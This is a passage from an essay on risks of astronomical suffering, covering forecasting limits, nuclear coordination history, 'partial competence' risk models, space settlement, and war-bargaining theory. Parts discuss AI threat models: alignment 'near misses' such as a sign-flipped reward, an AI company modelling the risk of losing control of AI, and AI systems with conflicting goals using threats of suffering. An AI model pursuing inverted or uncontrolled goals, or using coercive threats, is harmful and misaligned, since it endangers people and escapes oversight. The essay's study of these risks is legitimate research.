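A forecasting method can work well for each person who uses it and still do harm when everybody uses it. Once the best known method is easy to follow, fewer people try unusual ones, so that method improves more slowly. For example, most companies would probably gain from adopting basic good management, but management advances because somebody tries an idea that looks unlikely to work. This is a reason to keep funding some experiments that a well-calibrated forecaster would expect to fail, but not a good reason to withhold the basics from everyone else.

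Averaging opinions has a similar drawback. People with very unusual views are sometimes badly wrong and sometimes right long before anyone else. Isaac Newton had both kinds of idea, and his bad ones seem to have done little harm compared with the good that came from the others. If that is typical, a procedure that removes all eccentric opinions does more harm than good. Mellers and colleagues describe a partial remedy, an algorithm that improved accuracy by adjusting its forecast when the spread of opinions suggested a contrarian minority. But researchers could check that algorithm against real outcomes, whereas concern for simulated minds is a minority view with no outcome to check it against. Simple averaging would give that view little weight.

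AI could make opinions even more uniform. *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins et al., 2025) discusses AI systems that help people reason through a problem. If all officials used the same system, they might converge on policies that ignore local needs, and a central bank that relied on it heavily would be vulnerable to an outage. Doctors who always consulted such a system might lose some of their own ability to diagnose. The paper suggests encouraging competition among developers, keeping places where people think together without AI, and tracking whether research is becoming narrower. Competition would help less, though, if the rival systems learned from much the same material. The paper is a commentary, so it shows how the harm could occur but not how likely it is.

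Another problem is *legibility*, because people can only pool judgements that they can put into words or numbers. An experienced diplomat might handle a real crisis very well, yet do no better than anyone else at estimating the probability of a step in an abstract model. Prediction markets partly avoid this problem because their questions are about concrete, near-term events that the diplomat can picture. S-risks are neither concrete nor near, so this remedy is least available for them, even though they are where it would be most useful.

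What people measure can also change what they care about. A government that wants to improve the long-term future needs some measure of success, and the yearly probability of human extinction is a natural choice. It could then report steady progress while expected suffering rose, because a lower risk of extinction makes every kind of future in which humanity survives more likely, including those with vast suffering. Measuring the expected value of the whole future instead would bring back the dispute over how much happiness makes up for a unit of suffering. I don't think any metric avoids this dispute.

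A research group that studies a strange-sounding belief about consciousness may look as though it holds that belief, and lose allies. It is therefore sensible to check first whether the group's decision depends on the belief. Usually it doesn't, and the group can leave the subject alone. Decisions about s-risks often do, however, because much of the expected suffering in software depends on how likely such beliefs are to be true. Suppose a model of future suffering depends heavily on whether one of these beliefs has a 0.1% or a 1% chance of being true. The belief is probably false either way, but the higher probability implies ten times as much expected suffering.

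I worry most that one method will dominate for decades. A tool might work very well on questions with plenty of data and fairly high probabilities, and earn everybody's trust there. People would then use it for rare and unprecedented events, where it might be wrong without anybody noticing. Defenders can say that such tools spread slowly, so their makers have time to watch how people use them and correct mistakes. That is a good answer for forecasts of petrol prices, where a bad tool's errors soon become obvious, but a poor one for questions that never resolve.

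These are all ways tools fail to improve judgement. A separate problem is that unscrupulous people can still use tools that do improve it, and such tools can still be used for harmful aims.

### Has humanity been careful or lucky?

The evidence on coordination comes mostly from history. Buck (2020), in *How good is humanity at coordination?*, describes two opposite reactions to the history of nuclear weapons. Some people see many near misses and reckless decisions, such as the Soviet "dead hand" system for automatic retaliation, and conclude that humanity can't handle very dangerous technology. Others see that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war, or set one off by accident, since 1945, and conclude that humanity handles it rather well.

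Buck leans towards the pessimists, but admits that they would have lost a bet on the outcome. He thinks they would have won most bets on how people behaved along the way. Suppose a pessimist in 1945 gave a 30% chance to decades without nuclear war and an optimist gave 90%. The peace then favours the optimist's picture of the world by three to one. Now suppose the pessimist gave a 30% chance to some particular piece of recklessness and the optimist only 5%. If it happened, it favours the pessimist by six to one, and two such events, if independent, outweigh the peace by twelve to one. (The 30% and 5% are Buck's figures, and the 90% is added for illustration.)

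Optimists answer that only the bet on the outcome concerns what anyone cares about, and that dramatic stories of near misses are often unreliable. David Manheim, replying to Buck, also doubts that the pessimists would have won so many of the other bets. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and limits to strategic arms, and set up international inspections. South Africa, Libya and several former Soviet republics gave up their weapons or programmes. A pessimist who bet each year against any such step would have won in many years but lost in others. I find this a strong reply because it uses the same kind of evidence as the near misses to support the opposite conclusion.

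If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to discuss it, so people always look back on a history without extinction, however dangerous it was. One commenter, Vaniver, thinks this effect makes the peaceful record much less reassuring. Rohin Shah replies that it matters much less for disasters that most people would survive. No man-made catastrophe has killed even 10% of humanity (the Second World War killed about 2%), and if one had, plenty of people would be left to notice.

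In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden gives an example in which humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling nuclear weapons. If it is competent, there is a 70% chance that everyone survives, a 20% chance that only 5% do, and a 10% chance that nobody does. If it is incompetent, the chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. We then observe that everyone survived.

An ordinary update compares 70% with 10% and raises the probability of competence from 50% to 87.5%. But some philosophers hold that you should reason as if you were a random person from among those who actually exist, which makes it irrelevant how often *nobody* exists. Nearly all the people alive after the danger are in worlds where everyone survived, whether humanity is competent or not. On that view the probability rises only to about 52%, so the peaceful record is almost no evidence of competence.

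The result changes a lot if nuclear war is less deadly. If the chances of peace stay at 70% and 10% but every war kills a tenth of humanity, the second method gives about 87%, nearly the same as the ordinary update, which supports Shah. Finnveden thinks total extinction is far less likely than his example assumes, and points out that the 52% also depends on an arbitrary choice of whom to count. He also cites Sandberg's estimate, based on near-miss data, that allowing for survivorship changes the risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two. So survivorship probably weakens the optimists' case only somewhat.

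Another commenter suggests that people are good at forming groups to coordinate, but that these groups decay. He cites cheating scandals in the US nuclear force and withdrawals from arms control treaties. If he is right, 80 good years are weak evidence about the next thousand, and an s-risk could be much further away than that.

Shah thinks humanity does better when the stakes are higher. He applies this mainly to accidents, because nearly everyone wants to prevent those, whereas some people may want a conflict. An agential s-risk could well come from a conflict. An incidental s-risk looks more like an accident, but its victims may not include anyone who could prevent it.

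## Could a partly competent civilisation be more dangerous than an incompetent one?

The forecasting experiments suggest that people can become moderately better at foresight within a few years. There is no comparable evidence that a whole civilisation could become extremely wise that fast, so moderate improvement is the realistic prospect for some time. That might be worse than no improvement if it leads to *partial competence*, which means having enough ability to attempt a dangerous venture but too little to carry it out safely. A toddler can't start a car and an experienced driver seldom crashes one, but a ten-year-old who can start one is a danger to everyone nearby.

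### How risk can rise before it falls

Let *c* stand for a civilisation's competence, leaving restraint out for the moment. The risk from a dangerous venture then depends on three things: the chance *a*(*c*) that somebody attempts it, the chance *s*(*c*) that the attempt succeeds, and the share *n*(*c*) of failures that cause vast suffering. Multiplying them gives

*R*(*c*) = *a*(*c*) × (1 − *s*(*c*)) × *n*(*c*).

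More competence should make attempts more likely and failures less likely, but it may also make each failure worse. A feeble attempt usually fails early, like a rocket that explodes on the launch pad, before it can cause suffering on other planets. A capable attempt often gets much further and uses far more resources before it fails. In a *near miss*, the result is terrible because the attempt got nearly everything right.

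These invented figures show how the three parts can combine:

| Competence | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it fails | Share of failures causing vast suffering | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 70% | 50% | 10% | 3.5% |
| High | 90% | 2% | 20% | 0.36% |

The middle civilisation is better at the venture than the low one but faces nearly nine times the risk. The high one fails one-fortieth as often as the low one but is only slightly safer.

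To find when risk rises in general, take the logarithm of *R*, which turns the product into a sum, and differentiate:

*R*′/*R* = *a*′/*a* + *n*′/*n* − *s*′/(1 − *s*).

So risk rises with competence whenever

*a*′/*a* + *n*′/*n* > *s*′/(1 − *s*).

Each term is a proportional change. If a small gain in competence makes attempts 1% more likely and the harmful share of failures 0.4% larger, failures must become about 1.4% rarer to keep the risk constant. That takes an extra 0.7 percentage points of success when half of all attempts fail, but only 0.14 points when a tenth fail. The same improvement in the success rate therefore reduces the risk much more when failures are already rare, which is why the risk in the example falls so late. With attempts 90% likely and a fifth of failures disastrous, the failure rate has to drop to about 2.2% to return the risk to its starting level. A civilisation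 that reached 90% success and stopped improving would still run a risk of 1.8%.

Real ventures needn't follow this pattern. If failures became rarer quickly at first, risk would fall from the start. If people are going to attempt something anyway, *a* can hardly rise, so extra competence increases the risk only if failures get worse faster than they get rarer. This matters for AI, which companies are already building, but much less for settling other stars, which nobody can attempt yet.

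If the middle civilisation became no better at such ventures but learned to avoid most of them, its chance of attempting one might fall from 70% to 10%. Its risk would then be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5%, a seventh of what it was and close to the risk at low competence. On these figures, most of the danger comes from ability growing faster than restraint.

### Space settlement

The Center on Long-Term Risk names space colonisation, by humans or by an AI with other goals, as a major way vast suffering could come about. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate covers only suffering, not whether colonisation would be bad overall. It also leaves out anything that people trying to reduce suffering might gain by bargaining with the colonisers.

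Besides wildlife and simulated evolution, he worries about "suffering subroutines", small learning programs inside larger AI systems that might work much as pain does in a brain. If they were useful, a civilisation might run them in enormous numbers. Rival powers might also simulate many possible battles in detail before fighting one.

Tomasik's most general argument is that life on a planet's surface uses only a tiny fraction of its star's light, so a civilisation that captured much more could run far more computation than all the brains that evolved there. Even a modest rate of suffering in that computation could outweigh all the suffering the settlers relieved. He expects this to hold even if every planet within reach had suffering animals and the settlers were committed to helping them, which he doubts. But this argument fails if software can't suffer, and the 70% is his own judgement.

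The simple model counts only failures, but a settlement could achieve everything its founders wanted and still be full of suffering that they didn't care about. If *m* is the share of successes that cause vast suffering, they add *a* × *s* × *m* to the risk. When *m* is 1%, the three risks in the table become 0.42%, 3.85% and 1.24%, and the middle civilisation is still the most dangerous. When *m* is above about 6%, the highly competent civilisation is the most dangerous because it succeeds so often. Only a change in what the settlers wanted could then make settlement safe, because better engineering wouldn't prevent suffering that they didn't care about.

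There is also a case for going. If aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe, and would treat sentient beings worse than humans would, human settlement might reduce suffering by getting there first. Tomasik works through an example in which a settlement guided by human values causes half a unit of suffering and an alien one causes a whole unit. Humans should then go if the probability *P* that aliens would come later is above 50%. But humans may lose control of what they start, to an AI with other goals or to whichever settlers compete most ruthlessly. Let *Q* be the chance of that, and suppose the result would be as bad as alien settlement. The expected suffering from going is then *Q* + 0.5(1 − *Q*), so going is better only if

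*P* > 0.5 + 0.5*Q*.

If *Q* is 50%, this case for settlement requires *P* to be above 75%, which Tomasik finds hard to believe given how little anyone knows about why we see no signs of aliens. A civilisation that can launch settlers but can't ensure that its values prevail has a *Q* close to 1, and would need to be almost certain that aliens were coming. Partial competence therefore weakens this case for settlement too. Tomasik considers the result tentative. Different assumptions can reverse it, which is a main reason he is unsure whether settlement would increase suffering.

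Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars*, turns restraint into a rule. On this view people ought not to do something now if

1. it is effectively irreversible,
2. it carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe,
3. nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions, and
4. waiting would not forfeit comparable benefits.

Peppiatt applies the rule to sending life to lifeless planets, founding self-sufficient colonies and creating vast biological or digital populations. The ban would end once people could reliably prevent the suffering, because the third condition would no longer hold.

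The condition about waiting is the easiest to dispute. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, accepts that s-risks belong in any discussion of humanity's future in space. But it rejects most of Torres's picture of settlers in conflict, and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing there. Delay would be a far smaller loss than prevention. If civilisation could last a billion years, waiting a thousand years would lose about a millionth of that time, whereas never going could lose nearly all of it. So Peppiatt's rule looks reasonable if people would go later, but much less so if a pause tended to become permanent or a less careful rival would go in the meantime.

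Tomasik expects someone to keep developing the technology whatever its critics do, and the developers to end up with most of the power. He therefore favours a bargain in which suffering reducers accept space settlement and the settlers agree to precautions, such as not spreading wildlife or running cruel simulations. Suffering reducers would give up a very small chance of stopping settlement for a better chance of making it less harmful. The bargain would also protect them if he is wrong and settlement would reduce suffering. But the two sides would have to agree early, because the distances between settled stars could make later coordination impossible.

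### AI that almost shares human values

*Alignment* research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Tomasik argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that getting alignment almost right could be worse than not trying, even though this research seems like what a wise civilisation would do before building powerful AI.

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI built only to make paperclips might cause suffering, but only as a side effect. If an AI's goals concerned happiness and pain, a small error in how it represented them could have enormous effects. Tomasik gives two deliberately simple examples. In "SignFlip", an AI has a perfect description of human values, but a mistake replaces a plus with a minus, so it pursues the worst world by those values, and a more accurate description leads to a worse result. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people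 ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong and it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. He expects much less suffering per mind in this case because suffering isn't the AI's goal.

In both cases, people who spread their values may make things worse by those same values. If campaigners convinced the public that insects matter, an AI with the public's values reversed would torment insects as well as people.

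Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% or 100% and most somewhere in between. With no alignment research, the risk of a near miss is practically zero, because nobody has pointed the AI towards human values. With perfect research, it is also zero. The risk peaks somewhere between the two, so more research increases it before the peak and reduces it afterwards, and nobody knows which side of the peak the world is on.

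An accident at OpenAI resembled SignFlip on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training an early language model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. People picked the continuations they liked best, the training rewarded similar text, and a separate penalty kept the output close to natural language. Then a change to the code accidentally reversed the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the training still favoured natural language while rewarding the text that people liked least. Because the people rating the text had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

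The accident fits the near-miss argument well, because the parts that still worked made the outcome worse. The text was fluent, and the raters' honest judgements about what was bad steered the model towards writing it. But the accident affected only some text, and anyone who read it could see the fault. It shows that a reversal can produce something coherent, but it is little evidence of how often one would go unnoticed in a powerful system. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a form of restraint as a remedy. Toyota's factories have a cord that workers can pull to stop the production line, and a similar mechanism would have let any rater halt the training.

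People also have near misses without AI. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether an email warning about Podesta's account was genuine. One of them meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the attackers got into the account. A meaningless reply would have done no harm. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to free them. Traders have responded by trapping birds to sell for release, and hunters then catch the released birds again. Tomasik thinks human concern for animals still presumably prevents more suffering than it causes. He also expects ordinary human instincts to rule out the most extreme errors, but an AI might not have those instincts.

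In his most alarming calculation, the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI's concern for suffering could at most remove that millionth, whereas SignFlip would create all the suffering possible. So if the chance of SignFlip were above one in a million, giving an AI this concern would do more expected harm than good. Someone who cared only about creating happiness would have less to fear from a reversal, because it could destroy only the happiness that exists now, which is little compared with what could exist.

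Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. It depends heavily on the guess of one in a million. If the default were one in a thousand, the threshold would be a thousand times higher. The calculation also overstates how much more danger would come from greater concern for suffering. Nearly everyone already thinks that torture is bad, so an AI with ordinary human values would be catastrophic if a mistake reversed them. Further campaigning would mainly extend the harm from such a reversal to beings that most people now ignore, such as insects.

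Tomasik also points out that the curve shows only near-miss risk. An AI with a mistaken concept of happiness might still avoid causing extreme agony because humans object to it, while an AI built to maximise paperclips would have no such inhibition. A near-miss AI might also have such a mistaken concept of sentience that it created fewer sentient beings than a well-aligned one. Tomasik has no firm opinion on which kind of AI would cause the most suffering overall. He would encourage work on avoiding near misses, such as designing AI so that its goals are never one small error away from the worst possible ones, rather than more or less alignment research in general.

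DiGiovanni, in the guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, also finds the overall effect of alignment research unclear. The research should reduce the danger that an uncontrolled AI runs huge numbers of suffering computations or starts destructive conflicts, and it would give people a better chance to think before settling space. But an AI that shared typical human values might spread sentient life without preventing the suffering in it. Better control over AI would also help cruel people as well as kind ones, and partial progress could make near misses more likely. For these reasons he thinks alignment work is unlikely to be *robustly* positive for s-risks, meaning good under a wide range of reasonable assumptions. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* similarly argues that an AI faithful to today's flawed values could preserve and amplify society's moral blind spots.

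Partial success in controlling AI may also encourage people to build more powerful systems. The researcher Ben Garfinkel gives the example of a house-cleaning robot, which nobody would want to use until engineers had largely worked out how to make it do what people mean. He finds this reassuring because it gives companies a strong incentive to solve that problem first. It is less reassuring if methods that work on weak systems give people the confidence to build strong ones.

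None of this is a good reason to stop alignment research. Companies would still try to make AI do what they want, because an AI that ignored its users would be hard to sell. So nobody can choose the safe left end of Tomasik's curve, where no one tries to align AI. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that an AI far more capable than humans could help to prevent s-risks as well as cause them. If such systems are coming anyway, research aimed specifically at preventing near misses is easier to defend than either expanding all alignment research or stopping it.

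### When the extra ability goes to people with other aims

More generally, DiGiovanni thinks that the value of the future, judged by the values someone would hold after careful reflection, is probably a *non-monotonic* function of how much people increase wisdom broadly, meaning that some increases make the future better and others make it worse. As partial evidence, he mentions efforts to build a movement around AI, risks from biology, and the way technological progress made factory farming worse. In the AI and biology cases, warning people about a powerful technology presumably also advertises it.

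His explanation is that knowledge can be dangerous when held by people whose aims conflict with yours, even if they are competent. The meat industry set out to produce cheap meat and succeeded, so it is one of the harmful successes that the extra term *m* counts. If most of the danger comes from such successes, risk might not come back down at high competence.

A partly competent civilisation could plausibly be more dangerous than an incompetent one. Some past improvements in knowledge helped and others did harm, as we would expect if greater competence sometimes reduces danger and sometimes increases it. But this pattern alone doesn't show whether the next improvement would help, so it gives little guidance on what to do next.

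In an online discussion of how better collective decisions could backfire, one participant described a "valley of bad decisionmaking" that a group might enter as it improved. The group might act more effectively against people it hates, or its economy might grow faster and lead to more meat-eating or higher carbon emissions. The participant added that people tend to commit their worst violence in groups that believe they are doing good, so better judgement could help such a group commit greater atrocities. This assumes that the group gets better at choosing means while its beliefs about its enemies stay the same. If it also examined those beliefs, it might discover that its reasons for hatred were false. A group is therefore most likely to enter the valley if its planning improves much sooner than people's understanding of each other.

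Tools for better decisions might even favour unscrupulous people, who can use dishonest methods as well as honest ones. But collaborative tools tend to work best with many contributors, and the more people join a plot, the more likely one of them is to expose it. A narcissistic leader may also reject a tool that lets subordinates question his authority. Neither obstacle would stop a harmful policy that most people openly support.

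### Are near misses too rare to matter?

A reader of the near-miss argument asked for a more realistic example than SignFlip or MisconfiguredMinds, one that might reasonably result from people doing only 95% of the necessary research. The request is fair because engineers can check for sign errors, and separate teams can specify an AI's goals independently and compare the results. If such precautions work, near misses might be extremely rare.

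In the simple model, making *n* a hundred times smaller divides the venture's risk by a hundred at every level of competence, so the middle civilisation still faces the most risk from it. But the venture then matters less compared with other s-risks, such as those from ignorance and rivalry. Suppose, again with invented figures, that moving from low to middle competence reduces those other risks from 3% to 1% in total. With the original figures for the venture, total risk still rises from about 3.4% to 4.5%. If *n* is a hundred times smaller, it falls from about 3.0% to 1.0%. So if disastrous failures are rare enough, the reduction in other s-risks far outweighs the added risk from the venture.

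That comparison treats all s-risks as equally bad. An outcome with a thousand times as much suffering matters just as much if it is a thousandth as likely. SignFlip might be that much worse than a typical s-risk, in which case showing that it is rare wouldn't be enough to dismiss it. MisconfiguredMinds is less extreme, so rarity would be a stronger reason to dismiss it.

Another reply is that people who rush into ventures they can't manage aren't wise. Restraint is part of civilisational wisdom, and better foresight may encourage it. Some people worry that better-calibrated forecasts would stifle innovation, because entrepreneurs often rely on overestimating their chances. That would be a loss for most businesses, but a little more caution about irreversible ventures in space might be very welcome.

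The reply is right about the meaning of the word, but foresight and coordination can improve without restraint. Restraint is also unusually hard for a whole civilisation, because everyone who could attempt the venture has to hold back. Suppose ten powers could each launch an irreversible settlement, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given century. Each looks very cautious, but the chance that at least one launches is about 40%. A programme that spread the necessary skills to more powers would raise that chance even if each were just as careful.

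### Would it be safer to hurry?

If competence is going to rise anyway, staying partly competent for longer may be the worst option. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1% per decade while civilisation is partly competent. If that period lasts ten decades, the total risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. If it lasts five, the total risk is about 4.9%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop this argument for existential risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They give two reasons why faster development across the whole economy might reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and it makes society richer sooner, which makes people willing to sacrifice more for safety. Risk could then rise and later fall, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In the 2025 version they conclude that if any risky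 technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which faster growth can mean a bigger risk each year but fewer dangerous years.

Speed doesn't reduce every kind of risk, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses Bostrom's distinction between *state* and *step* hazards. A state hazard builds up with time spent at a given level of capability, as when a cruel ruler might at any moment seize a weapon that already exists. A step hazard comes with each advance, however long the advance takes. SignFlip is mostly a step hazard, because the danger comes from switching on a new system, and doing that sooner doesn't make the system's goals more likely to be right.

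Suppose the dangerous stretch includes five advances, each with a 1% chance of disaster, as well as the 1% risk per decade. Crossing it in ten decades carries a total risk of about 14.0%, and crossing it in five carries about 9.6%, with the five advances contributing as much as before. But if haste raises the chance of disaster per advance from 1% to about 2%, the faster crossing loses its advantage, and at 3% its total risk is about 18.3%. *Existential Risk and Growth*, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says that faster growth adds to the risk from new experiments if that risk rises more than in proportion to their pace. Tomasik's argument that races lead people to leave out safeguards is a reason to expect such a disproportionate rise.

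The hope that risk will fall once people are rich enough is also doubtful. According to a *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the Kuznets-curve model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when new technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. Without that link to consumption, he argues, the model gives no strong reason to expect the risk to fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a failure to coordinate could also prevent the fall. And because rich people may pay little to prevent suffering that falls only on others, an s-risk could stay high long after the risk of extinction has fallen.

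Waiting first and hurrying later could be better than doing either throughout. Gan models an AI company that has to keep the monthly risk of humans losing control of AI below a limit, without reaching any milestone more than a year late. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power keeps growing, starting a year late lets it follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for more safety research. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed from the start. That holds even if safety research is barely productive enough for the company to meet both limits.

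The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the contrast is only an illustration. The timing of the wait matters more than the exact figures. Waiting adds little risk before the dangerous stretch begins, when the state hazard is low, but much more in the middle of it. Humanity is still well before that stretch in settling other stars, so it can spend a long time learning at little risk. Companies already run capable AI systems, however, so a pause in AI development would prevent new step hazards while the state hazard of the existing systems continued.

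## Does better coordination prevent s-risks or entrench them?

Delaying space settlement achieves little if one power refuses to wait, so it requires coordination. Coordination could also prevent the conflicts that might lead to some of the worst s-risks. But powers can also coordinate to oppress others, and an agreement that nobody can break is hard to correct if it turns out to be a mistake.

### How conflict could cause astronomical suffering

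With s-risks, the greater worry about conflict is that somebody might create suffering as a bargaining tool, rather than cause it as a by-product of war. A threat works best if it targets whatever the other side most wants to avoid, which for a compassionate opponent could be the torment of a vast number of beings. Baumann considers such threats one of the most plausible ways the worst outcomes could arise, and DiGiovanni has a similar worry about AI systems with different goals.

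Some of the suffering might also be punishment. DiGiovanni notes that many people think those who break basic norms deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and that hostility to outsiders can strengthen this view. A victor who held this view and had very advanced technology might keep hurting the losers long after doing so had stopped being useful.

Carrying out a failed threat usually leaves both sides worse off, so intelligent rivals have good reason to settle first. If intelligence alone made them settle, a wiser civilisation would have little to fear from conflict.

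### Why rational rivals still fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when they could agree to the likely result and avoid the costs of war. Suppose A and B are disputing 100 units of territory. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side the equivalent of 10 units. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

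In general, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war as shares of what is at stake. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share is between

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The width of this range equals the total losses from the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the disputed issue can be divided. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or draw lots.

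He finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose B would lose either 10 or 30 units by fighting, and only B knows which. To avoid war, B would let A have up to 70 units if it would lose 10, and up to 90 if it would lose 30. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If A demands 90, it gets 90 if B would lose 30, and a war worth 50 to A if B would lose 10. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B would lose 30, demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average, so A demands 90 and accepts a 40% chance of war.

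B could say that its cost is low, but it would say so even if its cost were high, so A learns nothing. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to bluff. To be believed, a state has to do something it would avoid if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops, and that can make war more likely.

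States also hide their strengths. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked immediately. These estimates add up to nearly 150%, and in the example above, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances total more than 120%. Japan's leaders had much better intelligence about both armies, but a state that reveals its military plans may lose the advantage those plans give it.

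Fearon's other reason is that states can't always make promises they will have a reason to keep. Suppose 100 units are at stake every year for ten years, and one war would settle all ten years, with each side again losing 10 units by fighting. A is arming quickly, so B's chance of winning is 40% now but will be 5% from next year. A yearly split of 60 to 40 would give A 600 units and B 400 over the ten years. Both would prefer that to war now, which would leave A with 590 on average and B with 390.

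But from the second year, war would be worth 0.95 × 900 − 10 = 845 to A, so A would no longer accept the 540 units that the deal gives it. So B can expect at most 55 of the remaining 900. Even if A gave up all 100 units in the first year, B would get at most 155 in total. B therefore attacks now, although both sides know of a better deal.

Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause several of these commitment problems, including disputes over objects that affect later bargaining, such as the Golan Heights. New technology could shift power faster than armies ever have, so this danger may grow.

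Conflicting ideas of fairness can also prevent agreement. A might claim 60 units because that matches its chance of winning, while B thinks A should get only 55 because B has more people to feed. Both splits are better than war, but if each side has firmly committed to the one it considers fair, they may fight anyway. DiGiovanni mentions this as a danger for AI systems that different developers train separately.

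Better coordination could help with all these problems. Inspectors can confirm how strong each side is, treaties can slow sudden shifts in power, and courts can make promises binding. These are good reasons to expect a wiser civilisation to have fewer wars. But *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> include only what the two sides lose by their own standards. If war would torment a trillion simulated minds that neither side cares about, the range of deals both sides would accept stays the same. The deal they choose might also torment those minds, and the model wouldn't count that as a cost.

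### What compromise offers people who want less suffering

The minds could still benefit if somebody with bargaining power cared about them. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups, deep ecologists and animal welfarists, competing to control the first general AI and, with it, the long-term future. The deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each group has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so competing has an expected value of 50 for each.

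But the ecologists may care more about diversity and large, majestic animals than about huge numbers of termites. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. If each group values this result at 60, each prefers it to an even chance of getting everything it wants.

Compromise could be especially useful to people who mainly want to prevent suffering, because they don't need much of the universe for themselves. Suppose they have a 5% chance of controlling the future, and everyone else would run computations that cause 100 units of suffering. Without a deal, expected suffering is 95 units. If making those computations painless would use up 3% of the others' resources, the suffering reducers could offer to give up their 5% chance if the others agreed to do it. The others would then have 97%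 of the resources for certain instead of 95% on average, and expected suffering would fall to zero.

If painless computations cost 10%, the same 5% would pay for replacing at most half of the painful ones, and suffering would fall to 50. So the benefit depends a lot on how cheaply people can avoid the suffering, which nobody knows yet. (These figures are only illustrative, but Tomasik describes the same trade, with suffering reducers giving away stars and planets that they might otherwise have controlled.)

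He admits that such bargains reflect power and that "might makes right". Animals and simulated minds have no power of their own, so they get only what their supporters can obtain for them. If those supporters are gaining influence, they might do better to wait before bargaining, as founders of a growing company might wait to sell. But waiting can go wrong. Google offered $5.75 billion for Groupon in 2010, and by 2012 Groupon was worth less.

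Some parties may not want to compromise. If a group thinks the value of a giant happy mind grows with the square of its size, getting half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to them as getting all of it. A 50% chance of getting all of it is worth half as much on average, so they would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. Sacred values are more common, and offering people money to give one up can make them less willing to compromise, although they may accept a concession on another sacred value.

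People also fail to make many simple deals. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun control or abortion debates take some of the money they spend cancelling each other out and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this. He suggests that each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, and that some donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy. A better understanding of the facts would reduce overconfidence but not the desire to show loyalty.

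Peace makes compromise easier. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), disasters such as engineered pandemics could increase the risk of war, speed up AI races and leave less room for compromise. Even people who care only about suffering may therefore want to prevent them, though the essay describes the question as quite unsettled.

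Distance would make compromise harder. Our galaxy belongs to a supercluster about 110 million light years across. If representatives of the outermost galaxies met at its centre, one round of talks would take about 110 million years. Inspectors would need protection from the governments they were inspecting, and nobody could send help in time. Even a bargain made before anyone leaves might not last, since settlers' goals could change over billions of years, as Tomasik thinks they probably would.

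### How a united civilisation could keep its mistakes

An agreement that lasted for billions of years would prevent wars over whatever it settled, but it would also preserve the moral errors of the people who made it. Tomasik repeats the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be killed and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them. People with terrible values have the same kind of reason to protect theirs. Tomasik imagines a farmer who supports slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind, even by honest argument.

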